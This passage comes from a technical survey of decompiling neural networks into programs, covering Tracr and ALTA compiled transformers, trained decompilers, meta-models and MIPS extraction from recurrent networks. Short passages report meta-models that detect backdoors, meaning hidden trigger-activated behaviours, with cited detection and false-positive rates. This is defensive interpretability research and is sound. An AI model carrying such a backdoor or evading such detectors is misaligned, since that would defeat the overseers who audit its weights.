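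The model did the task as well with six coordinates as with the original 14. In a version with eight, the variables that mattered (the input token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept separate directions. The coordinates for the irrelevant letters disappeared, and the positions, only one of which is active at a time, had overlapping directions. This agrees with what Elhage, Hume and colleagues found in their toy networks. A new effect was that `is_x` and the input token "x" partly shared a direction, apparently because they carry nearly the same information.

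A second program sorts numbers without duplicates. Its compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model, where 1 would mean the same direction. The researchers traced the difference to one variable, the position to which each number should move. The compiled model stored it using a separate coordinate for each possible position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

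The compressed model's steps changed, though its answers stayed correct, even though training explicitly penalized such differences and could adjust only one matrix. If someone decompiled this model and recovered the original source code, the program would have the correct outputs and roughly the correct plan, but it would misrepresent how the network stores a key variable. Lindner and colleagues called this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the source code was no longer the exact ground truth.

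### ALTA: programs that training does not find

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) described a language and compiler that removed two of Tracr's restrictions. ALTA allows loops by compiling to a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, and a program can specify when to stop. It also replaces the lookup tables in the MLPs with a list of rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable to this". Each rule includes only the variables it depends on, so the MLP needs one hidden unit per rule rather than one per combination of values. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reduced the number of weights further, partly by storing each yes-or-no variable in one coordinate where the original compiler used two.

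The benefit is clearest in ALTA's program for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program parses the command into a tree, then traverses it to produce the actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

Shaw and colleagues used ALTA mainly to compare what a transformer can express with what it learns. Their simplest case was parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One program passes a running answer from left to right, one position per layer. Each layer does the following:

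```python
def layer(parity, done):
    new_parity, new_done = parity[:], done[:]
    for i in range(1, len(parity)):      # every position at once
        if done[i - 1] and not done[i]:
            new_parity[i] = parity[i] ^ parity[i - 1]   # exclusive or
            new_done[i] = True
    return new_parity, new_done
```

Only the start marker, which has parity 0, begins as "done". For the string 101, the values [0, 1, 0, 1] become [0, 1, 1, 0] after three layers, and the final 0 means that the number of 1s is even. ALTA expresses this program in seven rules, and the program works on strings of any length if the model has enough layers. Another program needs only one layer. Its attention head counts the 1s, and its MLP looks up whether the count is odd or even, using a separate entry for each possible count.

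The researchers trained transformers on strings of up to 20 digits, with 8 or 40 layers, with and without shared weights, and with two ways of encoding positions. All eight versions scored 100% on strings of those lengths, but between 49% and 65% on longer strings and between 48% and 52%, which is chance, on strings with more than twenty 1s. The better versions handled longer strings only when the number of 1s had appeared in training, just as the counting program would. Some of these networks had enough layers to run the seven-rule program on every test string, but none behaved as if it had learned that program.

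Shaw and colleagues also compiled all the weights except the MLP's, which they trained on the values of all the program's variables before and after each step. With the seven-rule program, the network scored 100% at every length tested. With the counting program, it scored 100% on strings of up to 20 digits, 78% on longer strings and 50% on strings with more than 20 ones.

Their explanation depends on whether the training data use every part of a program. They call a set of rules minimal if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change the result on some training input. They proved that when the rules are minimal, the compiled MLP weights are a local optimum of the training objective, in the sense that slightly changing any single weight makes the result worse. This fails when the rules are not minimal, because the data leave some weights undetermined. For example, no training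 string contains 21 1s, so the data don't determine the counting program's answer for that count. The seven rules, by contrast, are all used even on short strings. However, the theorem assumes step-by-step training and does not explain why ordinary training favors counting. The counting program needs 31 rules for this training set, so ordinary training does not simply favor fewer rules. Shaw and colleagues suggest it may favor fewer layers.

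The results on SCAN fit that suggestion. The ALTA program solves every example, using up to 512 layers. Transformers with 2 to 256 layers in each of their two halves all fitted the training data, but none scored above 13% on the hardest test sets, and adding layers did not help. Other researchers have used restricted dialects of RASP, such as RASP-L and C-RASP, to predict which tasks a transformer will learn well enough to handle longer inputs.

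We should expect a decompiler to return the program that a transformer learned, including its failures. A faithful program for one of the parity networks would probably look like a table of counts that stops being reliable after 20. Shaw and colleagues inferred this from the networks' behaviour without examining their weights, so the internal steps could still differ from those of the counting program.

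### Test cases with a known answer

Compiled transformers can be used to test interpretability methods, but writing RASP by hand is slow. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs and their compiled weights, with up to 2.7 million parameters per model. Most programs were simple, with between 3 and 10 RASP operations, though one had 43. They hoped that language models would write the programs. GPT-4-turbo, the best model they tested, wrote correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks, mostly the easy ones, with five attempts at each. It succeeded on 96% of the same tasks in Python, so its difficulty was with the unfamiliar language. Other researchers randomly generated many more RASP programs to train decompilers.

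Thurnherr and Scheurer warned against using compiled models to develop new interpretability methods, because a method that can interpret weights compiled by Tracr may fail on trained ones. They did expect any method that works on trained transformers to work on compiled ones too. Lindner and colleagues were less sure, since a method might depend on a property that only trained networks have. If so, failure on compiled weights would not always count against a method.

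In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measured how much Tracr's compiled weights differ from trained ones. In a Tracr model, most weights and activations are zero and no features are in superposition. For the "fraction of x" program, they compared histograms of the weights using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The compiled model's weights had a divergence of 6.87 from those of a network trained on the same task.

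They then built 86 transformers with a known structure but more natural weights, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. For each program, they matched the parts of a new transformer to the parts of the compiled one. During training, they ran both models on one input, replaced the output of a matching part in each model with the output that part gives on a different input, and penalized the new model if its answer differed from the compiled model's. They also disturbed the parts that had no assigned role and penalized any effect on the answer. Without this second penalty, some of the computation happened in parts that should have been idle. For the "fraction of x" program, the divergence from ordinarily trained weights fell to 0.16.

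The more natural weights also made the retrained models a harder test for interpretability tools. In almost every case, ACDC, a tool that searches for the parts of a network that matter to a task, identified the right parts at least as well in the Tracr versions as in the retrained ones. On the retrained models, ACDC clearly beat another method called Subnetwork Probing, which had seemed about equally good in earlier tests that included Tracr models. Each network still performs only one small task, so success on these networks is weak evidence that a tool will work on a language model that performs thousands.

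*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* is a recent paper that uses this technique to test a measure of whether two networks run the same program, based only on how similar their activations are. The researchers wrote six RASP programs that each decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count duplicates. From each program, the researchers made 100 transformers with different weights and layouts. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. Pairs with the same program scored much higher. All 600 networks solve the task at least 96% of the time, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them.

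### What Tracr cannot represent

Some differences between compiled and trained transformers come from RASP itself. RASP attention either selects a position or doesn't, and it weights all selected positions equally. A RASP program returns one definite answer, whereas a language model returns a probability for every possible next token, and many of the model's parts only raise or lower those probabilities slightly. ALTA programs also return one definite answer, and ALTA has only limited support for arithmetic on continuous numbers. Lindner and colleagues thought better compilers could remove many of Tracr's restrictions, but did not expect anyone to compile a full language model. They advised treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

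*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that RASP and Tracr assume MLPs with bias terms, a fixed vector for each position and a residual stream without normalization. Many current language models instead omit the bias terms, normalize the stream before each layer and encode position by rotating the queries and keys. Newer compilers therefore add a small program to an existing language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two projects that built a working processor into Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with public weights. The paper also compiles a small trained network into extra layers of a larger model.

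## Decompilers trained on compiled transformers

Tracr can compile any number of random RASP programs into weights. A second network can then train on these pairs of programs and weights to translate weights back into code, with the original program as the correct answer. A network that takes another network's weights as input is called a meta-model.

Because Tracr follows fixed rules, a programmer could write a decompiler that reverses them. Baker (2023) rejected this option in *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at the University of Cambridge, because such a decompiler would work only on networks that Tracr had compiled. A trained decompiler might learn something more general and also work on ordinary networks.

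### Half a million random programs

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, began with a program generator. It keeps a pool of variables that at first holds only `tokens` and `indices`. At each step it picks a RASP function at random, favouring those that are common in hand-written programs, takes the function's inputs from the pool and adds the result back. The functions are `select`, `aggregate`, `selector_width`, and two that apply an elementwise operation such as `abs(x)` or `x + y` to one or two sequences. After a set number of steps, the generator starts removing variables after using them. Most functions take several inputs and return one output, so the pool shrinks until only the program's output is left.

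Most of these programs were unusable. Some made Tracr fail, some compiled incorrectly, and some took minutes to compile when most took less than a second. About 533,000 programs survived the filters, each with 5 to 12 lines. In an account of the project, *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr expresses some worry that they cover too little of the language.

Each line of a program becomes four tokens, one for the function and three for its inputs, with blanks in any unused input slots. The line `v2 = selector_width(v1)` becomes `selector_width`, `v1`, blank, blank. Each weight matrix becomes one token. The researchers flatten the matrix into a list of numbers, add a few more for its shape, position and role, and pad the list with zeros to a standard length. The compiled networks have between 8 and 42 matrices each.

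The decompiler is an encoder-decoder transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. The encoder processes the weight tokens, and the decoder writes the program one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the preceding program tokens. Enlarging the training set from 50,000 to about 550,000 pairs raised the share of programs that the decompiler reproduced exactly from 15% to about 30%. More than a month of earlier experiments with other architectures and encodings, on a simplified dataset, had produced no reliable improvement.

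### Why more programs were equivalent than identical

Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, the decoder predicted each token from the correct tokens before it. In the second, it used its own earlier output instead, as it would in real use.

| Share of test programs | Correct earlier tokens supplied | Generating freely |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
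| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent to the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract combines the 30% from the first test with the 73% from the second, but only the right-hand column describes a usable decompiler.

The decompiler did better without help, which can happen when a program's lines can go in more than one order. Suppose a program defines A and then B, and neither depends on the other. The decompiler might predict B for the first line. In the first test, it then receives A as the true first line and predicts B again for the second. The result defines B twice and never defines A, so any later line that needs A fails. When the decompiler generates freely, it can follow its own B with A, producing a program that works although its text differs from the original.

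Some differences in the text are impossible to avoid. In one case the original program and the decompiled one applied different functions to the same variable:

```python
abs(x)
x if x > 0 else 0
```

These differ only for negative numbers, and here x came from `selector_width`, which returns a count, so x is never negative. Tracr's lookup tables cover only values that can occur, so the two versions should compile to the same weights. If so, no decompiler could determine which version the programmer wrote, and even a perfect decompiler would score below 100% on exact recovery.

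The 73% also needs some caution. "Equivalent" means only that the outputs agreed on test inputs, and matching a program's function is easier than matching its text. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, while only about 5% had an exact duplicate. Some functions are trivial, such as returning nothing at every position. Thurnherr first suspected that these explained the equivalent programs with different text, but found on inspection that the decompiler also recovered more complex functions. Thurnherr and Riesen generated the test programs separately but do not mention removing any that also occurred in the training data. Since about 5% of programs had a duplicate among just 10,000, more than 5% of the test programs probably had an exact copy among the 533,000, so memorization may account for part of the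 26%.

### Inverse Tracr and the move towards trained weights

Thurnherr and Riesen did not expect their decompiler to work on trained networks, whose weight matrices are dense and look almost random. They suggested adapting it to compressed Tracr models like those of Lindner and colleagues.

Baker had trained decompilers on such models a year earlier. The thesis describes three decompilers, each trained and tested on a different kind of network. The first kind came straight from Tracr, and the second was compressed. Networks of the third kind, which Baker called "natural", started with random weights and were trained until they reproduced the outputs of each layer of a compiled model.

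| Networks | Number of networks | Tokens correct | Programs at least 80% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.04% | 32.61% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.38% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.18% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The 73% in the first row is a share of tokens, so it isn't comparable to Thurnherr and Riesen's 73%, which is a share of programs. Baker's decompiler almost never recovered a whole program, even from compiled weights. Its task was harder, because the programs had up to 15 lines and it predicted all the tokens at once, without seeing its own earlier choices. The scoring was also harsh, because if the decompiler missed one line, every later line moved up one place and counted as wrong. Elementwise operations caused the most trouble, because Tracr merges those that run in parallel into a single MLP. Baker proposed generating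 one token at a time, and Thurnherr and Riesen's better results on compiled weights suggest that this helps.

Baker considered getting 60% of tokens right impressive for networks whose weights all came from training. The decompiler got at least half the tokens right in 89% of these programs, but at least 80% right in only 1%. A decompiler that had learned what RASP programs usually look like, but could infer little about the specific program from the weights, might produce the same pattern. Many tokens are easy to guess because the format fills unused inputs with blanks and sorts the lines by fixed rules. Baker gives no score for guessing without the weights, so it is hard to say how much of the 60% came from reading them.

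The drop from row to row is also hard to interpret, because the datasets shrank as the weights became more realistic. Tracr compiled a program in about 0.2 seconds on average, but each compressed network took about eight minutes of processor time to train, so the supply of examples, practically unlimited for compiled weights, became the main constraint. All the decompilers for compressed networks overfitted (memorized training examples) until Baker added a lot of noise and slowed the training down. Baker suggested reducing the number of examples needed by taking the decompiler for compiled weights and training it further on the other kinds, but did not try this.

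Huang and colleagues describe Baker's thesis and Thurnherr and Riesen's paper as attempts to recover programs from Tracr-generated models. This is a little unfair to Baker's third experiment, but even the networks in that experiment had to copy a compiled model layer by layer. Ordinary training doesn't impose that constraint, and it gives a decompiler no correct answers to learn from, because nobody knows which program an ordinarily trained network runs. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* proposes training networks to follow randomly generated flow charts, then training a meta-model to recover the flow chart from the weights. The idea is untested, and the parity networks of Shaw and colleagues show that a network can learn the right answers by a different method, in which case its flow chart would be the wrong label.

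### Shuffled neurons and shallow clues

Trained weights also differ from compiled ones in how their neurons are ordered. Tracr lays out a given program the same way every time, but in a trained network the order depends on the random starting weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change the function the network computes, so a layer of only 16 neurons has about 21 trillion equivalent orderings. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists such swaps among several changes to the weights that leave behaviour untouched.

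Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, tested a remedy on image classifiers. Each classifier had learned to recognize one of 1,000 kinds of object, and a meta-model had to name the object from the classifier's weights. Adding up to 400 reshuffled copies of each classifier to the meta-model's training data raised how often the right answer was among its top ten guesses from 47% to 86%. With the added copies, its first guess was right 71% of the time.

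Most of this success disappeared when Atkinson changed the task slightly, training classifiers to recognize two kinds of object instead of one. The meta-model's top two guesses included at least one of the objects 29% of the time and both only 1.4% of the time. Atkinson also shuffled a layer's neurons without moving their connections, which should destroy a classifier's behaviour. The meta-model still named the original object far more often than chance, so it was relying partly on overall statistics of the weights. A decompiler with the same weakness could write a plausible program for a network that no longer implements it.

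### Meta-models that answer questions

Thurnherr and Riesen also suggested asking for less than a whole program, for example only whether a network contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex, Baker and colleagues (2023) had already detected backdoors with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers resembled those in the training data, and with some success on other kinds of trigger. According to Atkinson, the group also used meta-models to generate RASP code from Tracr models.

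More recent meta-models can read ordinarily trained weights, but they produce descriptions or short answers, not programs. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe in plain language how fine-tuning, a further round of training, had changed them. *Imprint Reader* (2026) does something similar for changes it was not trained on. Given 100 attempts at each change, it produced an acceptable description for 16% of changes in behaviour and 2% of changes in knowledge.

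Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, came closer to decompilation. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict a tiny transformer's output, given its weights. When the language model had to compute a whole MLP in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. A classifier that read the residual stream and ignored the MLP scored 45.1%, so the language model had apparently learned to ignore the weights. They then split the calculation into five multiplications, one for each pass of the language model, and used ordinary code for the steps in between, which raised accuracy on new transformers to 99%.

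So the language model learned to multiply by weights it had never seen, but people had to supply the order of the steps, which a decompiler would have to work out on its own. Kabra and colleagues then turned to 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons, with answers from a fixed vocabulary. Trained only on networks with harmless faults, the model caught 94% of backdoors of a standard type, but it also falsely flagged 20% of clean networks. Detection across the full range of backdoors got worse when training started from the version that had learned to simulate transformers, so that skill did not carry over well to finding backdoors.

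General-purpose language models can write programs when given weights in a prompt, but *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that they may recognize a familiar training setup and guess the rest.

### Size and readability

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, a language model with 8 billion weights would need a decompiler with 8 trillion. Later work also used models larger than the networks they read. Atkinson used a model with 400 million weights to read classifiers with 1.2 million, and Kabra and colleagues used one with 3 billion to read transformers with about 2,000.

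A large model's weights are also hard to fit into a decompiler's input. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, can take in 131,072 tokens at once. iter.ca calculates that even if each token carried 4,096 weights, an input of that length would hold less than 7% of Llama's own weights. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest decompiling one part of a network at a time, but did not test this. Atkinson doubts that anyone yet knows how to divide a large model into parts without losing accuracy.

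Even a correct program may not help much. Thurnherr and Riesen write that it would be wrong to call their 5 to 12 lines of RASP human-readable, because a person can need several minutes to work out what they do. One of Baker's random programs, in the notation used above, begins:

```
v1 = select(indices, tokens, !=)
v2 = selector_width(v1)
v3 = select(v2, v2, <)
v4 = selector_width(v3)
v5 = aggregate(v3, v4)
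```

For each token, this program counts the positions whose index differs from it, then counts how many positions have a smaller count, then averages those second counts. Each line is clear, but the program has no purpose because a random generator wrote it. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the test programs, and there might be less of it with a network that had learned something useful. Thurnherr sees a deeper limit in the language itself and compares RASP to assembly code, the lowest-level notation that programmers still read. Readers would learn little about a model's goals or plans from a billion lines of RASP until someone built more abstract descriptions on top.

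## MIPS: turning small recurrent networks into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, a fixed procedure that trains a small recurrent network on a task and then turns that network into Python without human help. Unlike decompilers trained on compiled weights, MIPS doesn't need examples in which the right program is already known.

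### One update, repeated

For the i-th item of its input, a recurrent network computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the hidden state after that item, xᵢ the item itself and yᵢ the output. In MIPS, f and g are small feed-forward networks like the MLPs in a transformer.

The weights of f and g stay the same at every step, so a loop containing one formula for each describes the network on sequences of any length. Each layer of a transformer normally has its own weights and would need its own code. A recurrent network must also keep all its memory in h, so a decompiler can look for the program's variables there, whereas a transformer spreads them over many positions and layers. Most current tools for tracing a language model's computation explain one output token at a time, and Barez and colleagues describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a remaining challenge.

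### Shrinking and tidying the network

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five numbers define a network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. The limits set by Michaud and colleagues allow about 75 million combinations. MIPS ranks these by depth and then by hidden state length, smallest first. It moves up the ranking in growing jumps, training five networks at each size it tries, until one network makes no mistakes on a test batch of 65,536 sequences. Then it searches back down for a smaller size that also works.

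The hidden state size that the search selects can be informative. When the task was to output the number from k steps ago, the search selected a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, just enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

The weights of even a tiny network usually look random, partly because, as with the residual stream, one can transform the hidden state and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the outputs. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the weights. It makes the update matrix as close to diagonal as it can, so that the hidden numbers affect each other as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

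For a network that adds up the last five inputs, skipping this stage gave a correct program full of lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. After it, the body of the loop amounted to this:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
y = a + b + c + d + e
```

### Finding whole numbers in the hidden state

A program's variables have exact values, while a hidden state is a list of slightly noisy real numbers. MIPS assumes that the hidden states gather in tight clusters, each of which stands for an exact value. If the number of clusters is a power of two, it can treat each one as a combination of bits. If they lie on a regular grid, it can treat each one as a list of whole numbers. An integer autoencoder recovers the grid. For each hidden state h, it looks for a list of whole numbers k such that h ≈ Ak + b, where the matrix A and offset b are the same for all hidden states.

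When the hidden state is a single number, this only requires finding the greatest common divisor of the gaps between states. In the paper's example, the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the states are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, and the program can store 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead.

In two dimensions, MIPS finds the area of the grid's smallest cell from the areas of parallelograms with corners on the grid. Each of these areas is a whole multiple of the smallest cell's area, so the greatest common divisor of many of them gives that cell's area. MIPS then combines the sides of the parallelograms until it reaches a cell of that size. Because hidden states sit slightly off the grid, it repeats the calculation with different tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the most compact description of the data, counting both the size of the whole numbers and the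 remaining errors.

### Symbolic regression

Once every cluster has a label in bits or whole numbers, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS then needs a short formula that reproduces each table. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of an equation and the computer fits the coefficients. *Weights to Code* defines symbolic regression as a search over the form as well, balancing accuracy against complexity.

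For bits, MIPS can always write a formula that lists every row of the table where the answer is 1. If the answer depends only on how many inputs are 1, it also tries a formula based on their sum, and it keeps the shortest formula that works. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first. If none fits, it tries every formula of up to six symbols (|b − a| takes four) and checks each against 100 data points. These formulas use variables, constants and ten operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value. When the search finds nothing, MIPS inserts a placeholder, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

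### Binary addition from weights to code

One task is to add two ten-bit numbers, starting from the lowest bit. The search selected a network with two hidden numbers, four ReLU units in the update and a linear output, about 33 weights in all. The hand-built network below performs the same task with simpler weights and three ReLU units. Its input bits are s and t, and its hidden state (u, v) starts at (0, 0).

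T = (2v − u)/3 + s + t
u′ = 2·ReLU(T) − 5·ReLU(T − 1) + 5·ReLU(T − 2)
v′ = ReLU(T) − ReLU(T − 1) + ReLU(T − 2)
y = (u′ + v′)/3

On every input, the hidden state of this network is always one of four points, which form a parallelogram. In the trained network, Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states and found four tight clusters, also in a parallelogram. Following each point through one update gives the lookup table:

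| Hidden state | Output | Next state if s + t = 0 | if s + t = 1 | if s + t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 0) | 0 | P | Q | R |
| Q = (2, 1) | 1 | P | Q | R |
| R = (−1, 1) | 0 | Q | R | S |
| S = (1, 2) | 1 | Q | R | S |

To add 3 and 1, the network reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). It moves from P to R, stays at R, then moves to Q, and outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4 with the lowest bit first.

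Four clusters need two bits, a and b, and there are 24 ways to assign them. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Here that is P = 00, Q = 10, R = 01 and S = 11. With these labels, the output is simply a. P and Q lead to the same next states, and so do R and S, so the update depends on b and the two inputs but not on a. The new a is 1 when b + s + t is odd, and the new b is 1 when that sum is more than 1. Slightly condensed, the program is:

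```python
def add(s, t):                      # lowest bit first
    a, b, ys = 0, 0, []
    for i in range(10):
        a, b = b ^ s[i] ^ t[i], b + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        ys.append(a)
    return ys
```

This is column addition as taught in school, and b is the carry, though the reader has to work that out.

Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved it correct. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the Dafny code fixes their length at ten bits. Ten-bit numbers form only about a million pairs, so a computer could have tested both the program and the network on all of them. The proof covers only the program and doesn't show whether the network agrees with it on every pair.

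### What MIPS solved and missed

The benchmark has 62 tasks, and MIPS wrote a fully accurate program for 32 of them. A journal version of the paper lists which method MIPS had to use for each task, which gives this breakdown:

| Method | Tasks | Solved | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 18 | 17 | Sum of the last seven numbers | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Bit formula | 15 | 10 | Binary addition | Parity of the last four bits |
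| Search over integer formulas | 27 | 5 | Running total modulo 3 | Largest number so far |
| No suitable method | 2 | 0 | – | Recognizing palindromes |

More than half of the successes are linear tasks, and 11 of those are variations on adding up recent numbers or recalling an earlier one. A linear network is already a short list of equations, so MIPS mainly has to clean up the coefficients. The resulting program can still be odd, like the one for a running total, which starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus what is left.

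Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no exact formula fitted. This happened with |current| − |previous|, although a person could have guessed the rule from the table. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to find.

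The limits of the formula search probably account for more of the failures. Addition in base 3 needs the formula (b + s + t) % 3, which has seven symbols, but the search allows at most six. MIPS failed all five tasks on addition in bases 3 to 7. The formula for the larger of two numbers, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, needs ten symbols and division, which the search does not include. The search for bit labels also grows quickly, from 40,320 possible labellings for eight clusters to about 21 trillion for sixteen. MIPS solved the task of outputting the parity of the last three bits, which needs eight states in a network of this kind, but not the four-bit version, which needs sixteen.

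Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30 and MIPS solved 32, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo was given one input list and one output list of ten numbers and had three attempts per task, whereas MIPS's networks trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 sequences. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could add anything to language models, and said that the benchmark could never show that MIPS was better than a language model. Current models write far better code, so the 13 tasks are now of historical interest.

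### The case for scaling it up

Michaud and colleagues present MIPS as a proof of concept that networks can be converted into code automatically, which they say many people had thought too hard or too laborious. They see it as a step towards AI systems whose code a computer could formally verify. Since MIPS learns from examples of a task rather than human code, it might find algorithms that nobody knows. They also report that many failures were near misses, and they suggest adding floating-point variables and extending the method to transformers.

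The evidence for these hopes is thin. Michaud and colleagues wrote the task list by hand, choosing tasks that they expected a recurrent network to learn, and dropped any that their networks did not learn with 100% accuracy. All 32 programs solve problems that a programmer could solve in minutes. The longest hidden state in a solved task had seven numbers, while the longest in the benchmark had 81, for a task that MIPS failed.

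MIPS trains its own network and can make it as small as the task allows, whereas an auditor has to take an existing network as it is. The benchmark also scores programs on whether they solve the task, not on whether they agree with the network. These are the same on the tested inputs, because the networks made no mistakes there, but rounding a hidden state to the nearest grid point could hide errors that the network makes on other inputs. Omlin and Giles's automata corrected their networks' errors in much the same way.

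### Whether hidden states are discrete

Hidden states are likely to form clusters when a finite automaton can do the task. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network that robustly learns such a task must organize its hidden states to match the automaton.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe tracked how this happens during training. Their network had 100 ReLU units and learned parity from all strings of up to ten bits. They extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate path for every training string. When the training error reached zero, its states began to merge, eventually leaving a finite automaton. The network then worked on strings of up to 10,000 bits. The transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity never generalized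 this way.

Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to continuity. If two nearby hidden states should lead to the same outputs, moving one towards the other also improves its prediction, so training tends to bring them together. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every later output. In their theory, merging requires enough data and small initial weights, so a network can fit its training examples without containing a compact automaton.

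Other networks handle discrete tasks with continuous dynamics. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks on random noise to imitate processes that jump at random between a few states. The networks reproduced the statistics of these processes well, but their hidden states moved along closed orbits, slowing down in some regions. When the researchers increased the number of states in a chain-shaped process from two to five, no new slow regions appeared, so a program based on clusters would probably have had too few states.

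Real-number inputs are also a problem, because the hidden state can then vary continuously and no finite table describes it. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, includes recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers fully explained a network with 10 weights and more or less explained one with 32. They could not explain, as a whole, one with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They identified some of its parts, such as a neuron that approximately stores the largest number up to the step before last.

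ARC's standard is stricter than MIPS's because its researchers want to derive a network's accuracy from the weights, without running it on samples. A program that finds the second-largest number in a list would not be enough, and it would also differ from the network on the 4.7% of lists where the network is wrong. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton of ARC still described models of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

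### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later papers build on different parts of MIPS. *Weights to Code* applies symbolic regression to a transformer whose variables are discrete by design, so it doesn't need to find clusters after training. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* keeps the recurrent network and the clustering but produces a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads input. It maps each cluster and input symbol to the most common next cluster, and splits clusters whose transitions conflict.

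Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, went furthest in proving extracted programs correct. They trained small recurrent controllers that move around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The grid serves as memory, so a controller with a few states can do tasks that no finite automaton could do alone. To extract those states, they recorded hidden states from many runs and grouped any that lay within a small distance of each other. They then merged groups until each combination of group and symbol led to only one next group. If the groups conflicted, they halved the distance and started again.

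One of these controllers, with 4,335 weights, learned from 75 demonstrations to simulate Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can run any algorithm. Papazov and colleagues proved that the controller extracted from it correctly simulates every Turing machine with binary input of any length. They proved similar results for addition and multiplication of numbers of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers verified them.

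Testing could not have established this. Papazov and colleagues built a faulty 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the correct one on all numbers of up to three digits, the lengths used in training, but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of controllers, how long test inputs must be for agreement on them to guarantee agreement on all inputs.

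The proofs apply to the extracted controllers. Extending them to the neural networks requires assuming that further runs would never change the extracted states and transitions. In one test these stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. The method also requires a working algorithm in advance, because each training demonstration records every symbol that a hand-written program reads and writes, and every move it makes. It therefore cannot discover unknown algorithms, which Michaud and colleagues hoped MIPS would do.

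## Transformer Programs: training a network that converts into code

MIPS can write a program only if the network it has trained happens to store exact values. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead restricted the transformer so that every network training can produce corresponds to a Python program. They call these networks Transformer Programs. Converting one into code is automatic and exact, but training one is difficult.

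### What the network may do

A Transformer Program gives each variable its own block of coordinates in the residual stream, as Tracr does. In an ordinary transformer, all the heads and MLPs add their outputs to the same coordinates. The program's stream starts with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`, each with k possible values. Each head or MLP then appends one more variable.

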